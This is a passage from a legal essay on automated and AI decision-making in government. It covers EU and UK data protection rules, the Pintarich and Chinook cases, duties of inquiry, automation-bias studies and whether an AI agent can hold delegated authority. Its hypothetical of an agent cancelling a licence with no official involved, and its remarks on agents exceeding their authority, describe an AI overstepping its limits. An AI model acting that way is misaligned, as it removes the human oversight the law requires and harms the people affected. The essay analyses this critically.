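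The case concerned a private company, but its reasoning can apply to public bodies. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court relied on that reasoning in a dispute about software that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the public employment service still decided what help to offer, but the court held that the lower court had to examine how far the prediction determined their decisions. The same question would arise if a benefits office followed a fraud score almost automatically, even if an official had signed the decision letter.

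Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a criticism that the ruling replaced a fairly clear test, whether a human took part, with the question of how much the score influenced the decision. A court now has to determine that influence, and a citizen may struggle to prove it. The criticism has some merit, but the older test was easy to satisfy with a signature. A further ruling in February 2025 partly helps with proof by requiring the responsible organisation to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation claims a trade secret, an authority or court must assess the claim.

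The EU had not amended Article 22 by mid-November 2026, though the European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a statement of when fully automated decisions are allowed. The governments of the member states, meeting in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's early compromise text appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone.

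The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of its negotiating position, again describes a right not to be subject to decisions made without a human. It keeps a smaller change, which would let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. This would matter much more to lenders than to ministries, which depend on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

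The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position. On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes as planned. The United Kingdom, no longer bound by EU law, has already replaced its version of the article.

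### Authority and discretion compared

| System | Must a statute authorise the machine? | May the machine exercise discretion? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, general act | Yes, for each field | No |
| Bavaria | The 2022 act gives general authority | No express bar |
| France | Yes; the 2018 law gives general authority | Only by applying criteria fixed in advance |
| Italy | Not under the 2019 rulings | Yes for ordinary software, if a person can reject the result; AI may only assist |
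| Sweden | The 2018 and 2022 laws give general authority | No express bar |
| Finland | Yes; the 2023 law gives general authority | No; an official must make any individual assessment |
| EU, Article 22 | Yes, unless a contract or consent applies | The article does not address this |

Whether an office may automate a decision depends in Germany on the kind of decision and in France mainly on the kind of program. Suppose an office wants a fixed-rule program to decide pleas of hardship by awarding points for income, illness and dependants. France would allow this if the law let the office use those criteria. In Germany, section 35a would forbid it if granting relief was discretionary, however simple the program. Now suppose the office wants a self-learning system to impose a charge that has only one correct amount. Section 35a would not forbid this once a statute authorised the automation,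 but the French Constitutional Council's decision would, unless the authority controlled and approved every change the system made to its rules.

An AI agent that collects debts would have to judge hardship, which the German rule reserves to people. It would also have to choose steps that nobody had laid down, which is hard to reconcile with the French requirement that criteria be fixed in advance. Swedish law does not expressly impose either restriction. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies in Sweden too, so the legislation authorising the agent would still need to provide adequate safeguards for the debtor.

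## What the human official must contribute to the decision

A government that is not allowed to leave a decision to a machine, or does not want to, can have an official approve the machine's output. Italy's AI law, Germany's section 35a and Article 22 of the GDPR all treat a decision differently once an official has taken part in it, so it matters a good deal how much the official has to do.

### The tax office letter that nobody read

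Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, filed his returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed A$1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was tax, and about $335,000 was the general interest charge, which the law adds to tax paid late. His accountant asked the office to waive the whole charge, blaming the delay on Pintarich's long divorce proceedings. The Commissioner of Taxation may waive the charge if, for example, he is satisfied that special circumstances make this fair and reasonable. The Commissioner had delegated this power to a Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name, much like the officers in *O'Reilly*.

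Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December, carried the Deputy Commissioner's name. It stated that the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this "payout figure" included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich borrowed money in reliance on the letter and paid on the last day. The tax office continued to consider his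 request about the interest, refused most of it, and in May 2015 demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the charge, partly because the letter had led him to borrow.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the December letter, so it could not use that power again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges rejected this argument. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that his payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to waive the interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive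 more than $75,000.

The majority took this test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue. They also conceded that people might think the result unfair and feel less able to rely on official letters, but they thought such a mix-up "unlikely to arise very often".

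Justice Kerr dissented. The expectation that a decision involves human thought, he wrote, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He suggested that a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but a letter from the officer handling the taxpayer's request would pass. He compared the case to one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets back a version that says something else, and signs it unread. He found it artificial to treat the letter as a decision about when Pintarich had to pay but not about how much. He also noted that the bank had lent money relying on the letter.

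The tax office chose not to argue that Celantano had made a decision by mistake and that the mistake made it invalid, so the main question in the appeal was whether there had been a decision at all. At the hearing, the judges raised the possibility that Pintarich might rely on contract or on estoppel, a rule that can hold people to a statement that someone else has relied on. Pintarich asked to add both arguments, but the court refused because the tax office might have brought different evidence at the trial if it had known of them. Another taxpayer could still raise them at trial.

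The High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal that October (Huggins 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). A senior tax official then told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

On the majority's reasoning, a letter that a machine writes and sends may not bind anyone. Suppose an AI agent at a tax office reads a debtor's plea of hardship and replies that the office will waive the interest, but no official has considered the plea. Unless a deeming clause covers the letter, the commissioner may not have made a decision, even though the letter is in the commissioner's name. If the agent had written to refuse, that letter would not be a decision either, and the debtor could ask a court to order the office to make one.

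In practice the rule favours the office. Only the office knows what its officials were thinking, and its reason to prove that they gave the matter no thought arises mainly when the machine's output favours the person affected.

A later court could confine *Pintarich* to its facts. Celantano was a human officer who meant to send a letter about something else, and both sides accepted that waiving the charge required a decision. Huggins doubted that such cases would stay rare, and cited a 2017 count of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies that expressly let computers make decisions. But the majority's test probably matters least for those decisions, because the legislation provides a decision-maker. People are most at risk when they deal with agencies that have automated their letters without such a provision.

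### Visa officers and the Chinook tool

Many visa applicants in Canada have made the opposite complaint, that software decided their case and an officer only signed the decision. The immigration department uses this software, called Chinook, to process large numbers of applications. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays case information more conveniently. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. One part of Chinook sets out applicants' details in columns. Another offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt, as Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains.

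In March 2022, an officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. The officer noted that his business plan forecast more than $540,000 profit in its first year without evidence of any potential clients, and was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when his permit ended. Haghshenas argued that the decision relied on AI, in the form of software called Chinook, and could not be considered reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

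Justice Brown dismissed the case in *Majid Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). The evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which goes further than the department's own description of Chinook. But he considered the use of AI irrelevant because the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable either way, and any other approach "would elevate process over substance".

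The judge's second reason is much broader than the first. If only the reasonableness of the result matters, an officer could contribute almost nothing as long as the written reasons were good enough. But the judge also relied on the finding that an officer had made the decision, so the case does not support a refusal that no officer considered.

His approach follows from *Vavilov* (2019), in which the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to begin with the decision-maker's reasons and ask whether they justify the result. A judge who does that has little need to examine the officer's mental process, which was the crucial question in *Pintarich*. Applicants who challenged the tool have therefore usually lost, though some applicants have won by challenging the reasons.

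In *Raja* (2023), an applicant complained that Chinook let officers extract information and produce notes too quickly. He lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a student's application consisted mostly of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond said stock phrases are not improper in themselves, but the court must be able to see that the officer considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer barely responded to an applicant's explanation of why she wanted to change career, and the same judge held that the officer had not considered it adequately. He did not find that Chinook had caused the error, but on his reasoning, a tool that shows an officer only part of an application may lead to an unreasonable decision.

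The most thorough attempt to find out what Chinook did came in *Mehrara* (2024). An Iranian woman had a place on a management course at a Canadian university, but an officer refused permits for her and her son because the course did not seem a logical step in her career. She argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, and asked for the notes and spreadsheets it had generated. Justice Battista of the Federal Court called the fettering argument speculative. He ruled that the government did not have to produce the material because her evidence and the officer's reasons were enough to decide the case. He then set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with her detailed account of her plans.

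The applicant won, but learned little about how the Chinook software had affected her application. The judge did warn that routinely deleting what Chinook generates may not be good practice. Administrative Law Matters wrote that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the use of such technology, and suggested that critics would do better to file freedom of information requests or seek changes to the statutes.

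Courts have continued to rule this way in 2026. In *Kamyab*, the Federal Court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" and dismissed a challenge to a refusal of the same type of permit that Haghshenas had wanted (Yazdani 2026, *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*). In *Bista*, the court sent a student's application back for a new decision, holding that reasons supplied by the minister's lawyer could not replace the visa officer's own (Canadian Lawyer, *Federal Court remits case*). Karas and Asadi concluded in July that no ruling had found a decision unfair or unreasonable merely because an officer had used Chinook, so an applicant has to connect the tool to an ordinary legal error.

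A case from that November shows that this is much easier when the error is in the reasons. An adjudicator had relied on a citation that did not exist when removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judge said this undermined the decision. A false citation may come from an AI tool or a human slip, but anyone who looks it up can discover that it is false without knowing how the adjudicator worked.

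Signs of inattention can also appear outside the written reasons. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had exactly the same time stamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had reviewed it. Bellissimo (2026) also argues that risk indicators, case summaries and refusal templates do more than assist officers, because they determine what officers see.

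The Canadian approach works fairly well against Chinook because stock phrases often reveal a careless refusal. It might work less well against a language model, which could write a page of reasons mentioning the applicant's career plan, her business and her son's schooling. The page would look much the same whether an officer had weighed those points or only pressed a button.

### Asking whether the system works

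English law also tests what an official contributed by asking what the official took the trouble to find out. In the leading case, Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which admit children of all abilities. After a local election in 1976, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils for them within a few months, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and used a power in the Education Act 1944 to order it to carry out the original plan.

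The House of Lords found for the council. Lord Diplock first asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was good. He then asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer that question. The minister knew what the teachers had threatened, but had not established whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without them.

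Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it should apply when an official relies on AI. If a system's output materially influenced a decision, reasonable inquiry would cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relied on the system. A benefits office would need to know little about software that only sorted its post, but if it stopped payments based on a fraud score, it would need to know how often the score was wrong, and probably for which kinds of claimant.

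The duty is not very demanding at present. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to investigate and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. This is the *Wednesbury* standard, the traditional English test of irrationality.

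In the 2025 edition of his leading textbook on administrative law, as Huq reports, Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI. He calls for a stricter duty to inquire when AI plays a large part in a decision, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can be sufficient, because what a rational decision-maker needs to know depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the recommendation's reliability may become essential. The Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider a discretion is, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

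Huq and Craig would probably agree about an office that had made no inquiries, but they might well disagree about one that had only read the supplier's summary of its own accuracy tests. Under *Wednesbury*, a judge might consider that inquiry thin but not irrational. Under Craig's approach, the judge would examine more closely whether the summary was good enough. Huq's argument has the practical advantage that a trial judge could accept it without changing the standard of review, but it leaves the office more room for superficial checks.

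In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached equality law by using facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found that understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, whose duty was "non-delegable". A claimant should be able to make the same argument against an office that cites its supplier's secrecy in response to a *Tameside* challenge, although that challenge concerns a different duty.

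Individual caseworkers can hardly audit a model, so presumably the department would test the system and tell its staff where it was unreliable. The department would also have to repeat the tests, because suppliers often update their models and results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Articles 22A to 22D

British data protection law has its own test for the official's role. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retrospectively. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards.

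Under Article 22A, the scheme covers a decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under Article 22B, an authority may use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, in such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Article 22C requires safeguards for every decision the scheme covers. People must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations on several of these points, including when human involvement counts as meaningful.

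These articles do not give an office holder the power to decide by machine. A department must still find that power in its own legislation, as HMRC discovered. The articles also apply only to personal data.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has set out what it thinks "meaningful" requires. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the person involved should:

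- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Under the ICO's draft, the official must do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The official must review the decision before the authority applies it to the person, and the authority should record the review. Designing the system does not count as human involvement. This is almost the reverse of Finland's approach, which makes the people who write the rules answerable for the results. A reviewer who has authority to disagree but has resolved never to use it, like the Minister of Housing in *Lavender*, would presumably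 not meet the requirement either.

In the tax cases, HMRC persuaded the Upper Tribunal that officers had authorised its notices to file by writing the criteria and checking a sample of 200 cases. Neither activity would count as meaningful involvement under the draft. But the ICO also says that a system makes no decision when it only applies a simple rule that people have set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The scheme might therefore not cover many of HMRC's notices, though it would clearly cover an AI agent that assessed a plea of hardship.

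Huq points out that the Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, even when AI has strongly influenced the outcome. Adding a competent reviewer may improve the decision, but it also removes the claimant's right to contest it under that article, though not any ordinary right of appeal. EU law has been stricter since the SCHUFA ruling, under which an influential score can count as the decision itself.

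The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO separately asked for evidence about AI agents between 8 October and 20 November, to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

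In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that reviewers need the information and independence to form a view that the system's output has not shaped. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that reviewers must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A caseworker with four minutes for each file may meet every item on the ICO's list on paper and still approve nearly everything.

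### How well people check algorithmic advice

All these tests assume that a person with enough time and authority will notice when a machine is wrong. Experiments on this have had mixed results.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second, however, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither special deference to the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. The researchers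 suspected that a recent scandal over an algorithm used to police Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These experiments compared advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert. Their results are often cited against the idea of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, but people who follow a faulty algorithm no more often than a faulty expert may still be following both far too often.

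Evidence from real work can be more encouraging. At a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a risk tool to show staff some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information, including what the caller had told them, so they could tell when a score did not fit.

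Studies from 2025 found that people checked AI recommendations much less effectively. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

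Training does not seem to stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. Half of the doctors received language model advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample was small, but the doctors were qualified, were working in their own field, and could ignore the advice.

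A human reviewer working with a sound AI system may do no better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. In a Wisconsin trial, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge still contributed something, because the decisions would have been worse if the algorithm had made them alone.

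Few of these participants were officials using statutory powers, and a short experiment cannot show how attentive a caseworker will be after two years of mostly correct recommendations. Still, the pattern makes some sense. The hotline staff could compare the score with a caller's account, whereas people who had little besides the recommendation to go on tended to adopt it. A reviewer who sees only an AI system's summary of a file also has little else to go on, and would find it hard to notice what the summary left out.

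An official's signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone would have caught a mistake, though it is good evidence of who had authority to decide. It may mainly determine who takes the blame. The share of recommendations that officials reject is somewhat better evidence, but a low share could mean either that they have stopped looking or that the system is usually right. An office could find out which by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers send back. If Huq is right about the duty to inquire, an office that relies heavily on AI and never runs such a test may eventually have to explain why to a court.

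## Whether an AI agent can hold delegated authority

If a hurried reviewer adds little to a decision, a government may prefer to drop the reviewer and let an AI agent make the decision. Suppose an Act allows the transport minister to cancel a coach operator's licence "if satisfied that the holder is unfit", and the minister's department tells an agent to deal with unfit operators. The agent reads inspection reports, finds a small firm whose coaches failed three brake tests, and asks the owner for an explanation. He blames poor work by a garage and says he has since changed garages. The agent rejects this explanation, cancels the licence and sends him a notice in the minister's name. No official has opened the file, and the Act has no clause that treats a computer's decision as the minister's.

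The owner asks a court to quash the cancellation, and the department has to explain how the minister came to use the power. It could argue that the minister delegated the power to the agent, that the agent acted for the minister as a departmental official would, or that the agent was only a tool for carrying out a decision the minister had already made.

### The agent as a delegate

Delegation requires someone to receive the power, because the delegate makes the decision. Statutes usually specify who can be a delegate. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister delegate to "a person", and Sweden had to amend its law because municipal committees could delegate only to people. If the transport Act also refers to "a person", the department's argument depends on whether software counts as a person.

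Private agency law gives the clearest answer. A public delegate is not an agent under that law, but courts borrow from it when officials act for one another, as the High Court of Australia did in *O'Reilly*. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and the agent both consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must then be loyal to the principal, stay within its authority and obey lawful instructions.

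*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's commentary on software, under which a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Programs are disqualified because they are not legal persons, rather than because they lack intelligence. Under the Restatement, any person can ordinarily be given power to act for another, and the person's capacity affects only the duties they owe. A child can therefore buy goods on an adult's behalf, and a company, which has no mind, can be an agent because the law treats it as a person.

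The words "at present" leave room for change, and Kolt notes that the Restatement cites only one article for its position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Scholars remain divided. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that treating bots as agents with actual authority would create a relationship unrecognisable as agency. Matthew Scherer argued in 2018 that, under agency law, agents are already expected to use intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to disobey. Simon Chesterman's more practical objection is that a principal is not liable for what an agent does outside its authority, so agency law would help least when an AI system had gone furthest beyond its user's control. Treating the system as an agent would also presume that it could bear responsibility.

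In public law, by contrast, a decision that exceeds the decision-maker's authority is usually invalid. That would suit the coach owner, but it would be much worse for an operator who had bought two new coaches relying on a licence renewal that the agent had no authority to grant.

A legislature could give AI agents legal personality, as it has to companies. The minister could then sign a document delegating the power to the agent, but the department would still have to show that "person" in this Act includes artificial persons and that Parliament had allowed someone other than the minister to use the power. Legal personality also would not establish that software can be "satisfied" of anything. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's act does not count as the principal's if the law does not allow the principal to delegate it.

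Giving an AI agent legal personality might also weaken accountability. A delegate's decision is its own, so the minister could tell Parliament that the agent had cancelled the licence. When a company misuses a power, a court can make orders that its directors must obey, and creditors can pursue its assets. If the agent had no directors or assets, its legal personality would mainly make the minister less answerable for the decision.

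*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists have closely studied how to make a system do what its user wants and no more, but have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with, both of which are central to agency law. The coach owner is one of those outsiders. As the law stands, the delegation argument fails, and he should keep his licence unless the department has a better argument.

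### The agent as a departmental official

Under the Carltona principle, the minister transfers no power, so the department could argue that no legal person is needed to receive it. On this argument, the agent is part of the department and the minister accepts responsibility for it, so its decision is the minister's.

In his November 2025 lecture, Sales warned against assuming that the principle, or an express power to delegate to a human decision-maker, covers automated systems. He observed that legislators have very often not considered automated decisions, even when passing modern statutes. He did not say that courts must refuse to extend the principle, and his lecture is not a court ruling. But a department that relied on the principle would take a considerable risk with every decision its agent made.

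The case for letting ministers act through AI agents starts from practical necessity, a phrase Lord Griffiths used in *Oladehinde* to explain why ministers act through officials. The transport department might have a dozen officials to supervise 40,000 licences. An agent could read every inspection report on the day it arrived.

This is a weaker kind of necessity than the one Lord Greene described in 1943. A minister then could not have considered thousands of requisitions without officials, whereas a department could now hire more officials instead of using agents, though this would be expensive. In *Din*, the Federal Court of Australia refused to let officials act in the minister's name partly because he had no pressing need for them to. The department could reply that Lord Greene did not ask whether Britain might have appointed more ministers. Judges tend to accept the size of the government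 roughly as it is. That reply will become stronger if departments come to depend on agents and lose the staff who used to do the work, although they would then be relying on a necessity they had created themselves.

The department could also rely on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", so that old words can cover new inventions. Sales expected courts to use this principle when deciding what an automated system must take into account, and suggested asking why Parliament required a particular factor. A machine may serve Parliament's purpose well if that purpose was consistency, but if it was fairness, dignity or morality, the machine may not be able to treat the factor as relevant in the way Parliament intended. In the coach case, counting failed brake tests is a matter of consistency, but deciding whether to believe the owner is closer to a judgment of character. Sales thought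 AI was not, at least for now, well suited to deciding whether somebody is "of good character".

But the "always speaking" principle applies to the words of a statute, and the Carltona principle does not depend on particular words. Judges infer it from what Parliament must have known about how departments work. When Parliament legislated in 1985, it knew that ministers had civil servants but knew nothing of AI agents. The argument that Carltona covers AI agents is stronger for a licensing Act passed in 2026. Even then, the owner's lawyer could point to the statutes that expressly let computers decide benefits claims or issue tax notices, and ask why Parliament passed them if the principle already covered computers. The department's best answer is that Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

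Lord Greene's other ground was that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do. A minister could also answer for an agent, having chosen to use it, being able to have it switched off, and having no plausible way to blame it. But to answer for a decision, a minister has to find out what happened. The inspectors in *Oladehinde* could explain on oath how they had decided, and a lawyer could have cross-examined them. An agent can leave a very full log and write an explanation on request, but nobody can be sure that the explanation describes what actually produced the result. The minister would still be responsible, but would be less able to explain the decision and unable to discipline the agent that made it.

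Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, argues that the principle can apply to machine learning, largely because of the limits that would come with it. A court often cannot trace how a learning system reached its result, which makes an ordinary challenge difficult. It can decide whether the minister was entitled to leave that kind of decision to the system without tracing anything. Casale takes three limits from the cases:

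- After *Adams*, the more serious the consequences for the person affected, the less likely it is that Parliament meant anyone but the minister to decide.
- *Oladehinde* requires suitable seniority. A system has no grade or years of service, but a court could look at its record, such as how consistent its results are. At the least, the system must not be so flawed that no reasonable minister would use it.
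- *Bourgass* requires a close enough line of responsibility to the minister, so a court should look harder at a system that a private company supplied.

In the coach case, the seriousness of the decision weighs against delegation, since the owner loses his livelihood. How well the case meets the other limits would depend on the department's tests and its contract with the supplier.

Casale also draws on cases in which one decision depends on another. In a case about the London borough of Southwark, Baroness Hale held that the duty to house a "child in need" involved a series of judgments that the council could not delegate. Using an agent only to investigate may therefore still involve improper delegation. If the agent reports that the coach owner lied, and an official cancels the licence for that reason, the agent has made the judgment on which the official's decision depends.

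Illingworth, in the Bar Council's *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, is more doubtful about extending the principle. He reads *Oladehinde* as requiring a minister to consciously authorise whoever acts for them and to consider whether it is reasonable to accept responsibility for the results. He doubts that a minister could do this with a machine without first being satisfied that its decisions were explicable and demonstrably fair. This test is demanding, and many human officials might also fail it, but the law has never required ministers to prove that their officials meet it.

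A court might accept an agent as the minister's substitute for a task that needs little judgment and where mistakes are easy to correct, such as renewing the licences of operators with clean records. It would be much less likely to do so for the cancellation. If it did, the minister would count as "satisfied" although neither the minister nor any official had formed a view. The Australian majority in *Pintarich* would presumably find that hard to accept. Casale notes that English law has no equivalent requirement of a mental process, so the question is more open in Britain.

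### The agent as a tool

The department could avoid both problems by arguing that the agent never held any authority. On this view, the minister made the decision when the department set the agent up, and the agent merely carried it out. HMRC won its case about notices to file on largely this basis, because officers had written the criteria that the computer applied.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, made the best-known version of the argument for machine learning. They concluded that American agencies can generally use such systems without breaking long-standing legal doctrines, including the limits on delegation. According to Casale, they gave three reasons why courts would be unlikely to treat using an algorithm like delegating to a human. First, an algorithm has no interests of its own and pursues only the objective its users specify. Second, officials keep ultimate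 control over that specification. Third, algorithms typically work as measuring instruments, which agencies have always been free to use.

The point about self-interest is a good answer to *Carter Coal*, where the Supreme Court objected that coal producers could use public power against their competitors. A program that forecasts which mines will have accidents does not own a mine, so it has no competitors. The point is a less complete answer to the ordinary rule against sub-delegation. In *Allingham*, the committee could not let its officer choose the field for growing sugar beet, even though nobody suggested that he would gain from the choice.

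Casale replies that the three reasons suit fixed-rule programs but not systems that learn. A learning system may pick up correlations that nobody intended and so no longer pursue exactly the objective it was given. Officials choose the objective but don't control how the system reaches it. A system that draws its own inferences also takes over some of the judgment, which a calculator never does. Casale overstates the difference somewhat, since developers can stop a system from learning before an agency uses it, and an unwanted correlation is a fault rather than a motive. But her point about control has become more important since she wrote. Coglianese and Lehr's argument works best for a system that produces a number, such as the chance that an operator will have a serious accident within a year. An official, or a rule that an official wrote, then determines what happens at each number.

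An agent receives a goal instead. Kolt describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors", and gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not settle which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it can bring in other agents. The department's instruction to the licensing agent has the same gaps. If the department tells the agent to cancel the licences of unfit operators, the minister has decided nothing beyond what the Act already says, and the agent has to work out what unfitness means in each case.

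The department could write much fuller instructions, for example that three failed brake tests within a year make an operator unfit. If the agent cancels a licence on that ground, the minister can fairly claim to have made the important choice. But the Act says that the minister "may" cancel a licence, so the minister can excuse an operator who has fixed the problem. Requiring the agent to cancel after every third failure would fetter that discretion, as the Minister of Housing fettered his in *Lavender*. To avoid this, the department would have to tell the agent to make exceptions where appropriate, and the agent would then decide which exceptions were appropriate.

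The tool theory therefore works only for the part of a decision that can be settled in advance. It fails most clearly when the agent relies on something that nobody foresaw. While checking company records, the agent might discover that the coach owner's brother-in-law once ran a firm that lost its licence, and conclude that the owner is a front for him. The inference may be a very good one, but a minister who approved the instructions in March cannot have been satisfied then of something the agent found in September. This Act requires a finding about the particular holder, whereas a president can pardon a whole category of people without knowing who is in it, because the pardon power does not depend on a finding about each of them.

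British public lawyers nonetheless seem to prefer to describe AI as a tool. In *Decision making machines?*, slides for a barristers' training session, Lewin and Clapp (2026) use the heading "Tool not decision-maker" for AI's present role of assisting officials. They also list "Unlawful delegation?" among the challenges for judicial review. The description is accurate if the agent stops after investigating and an official decides, but no official decided in the coach case.

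### Instructions, permissions and other agents

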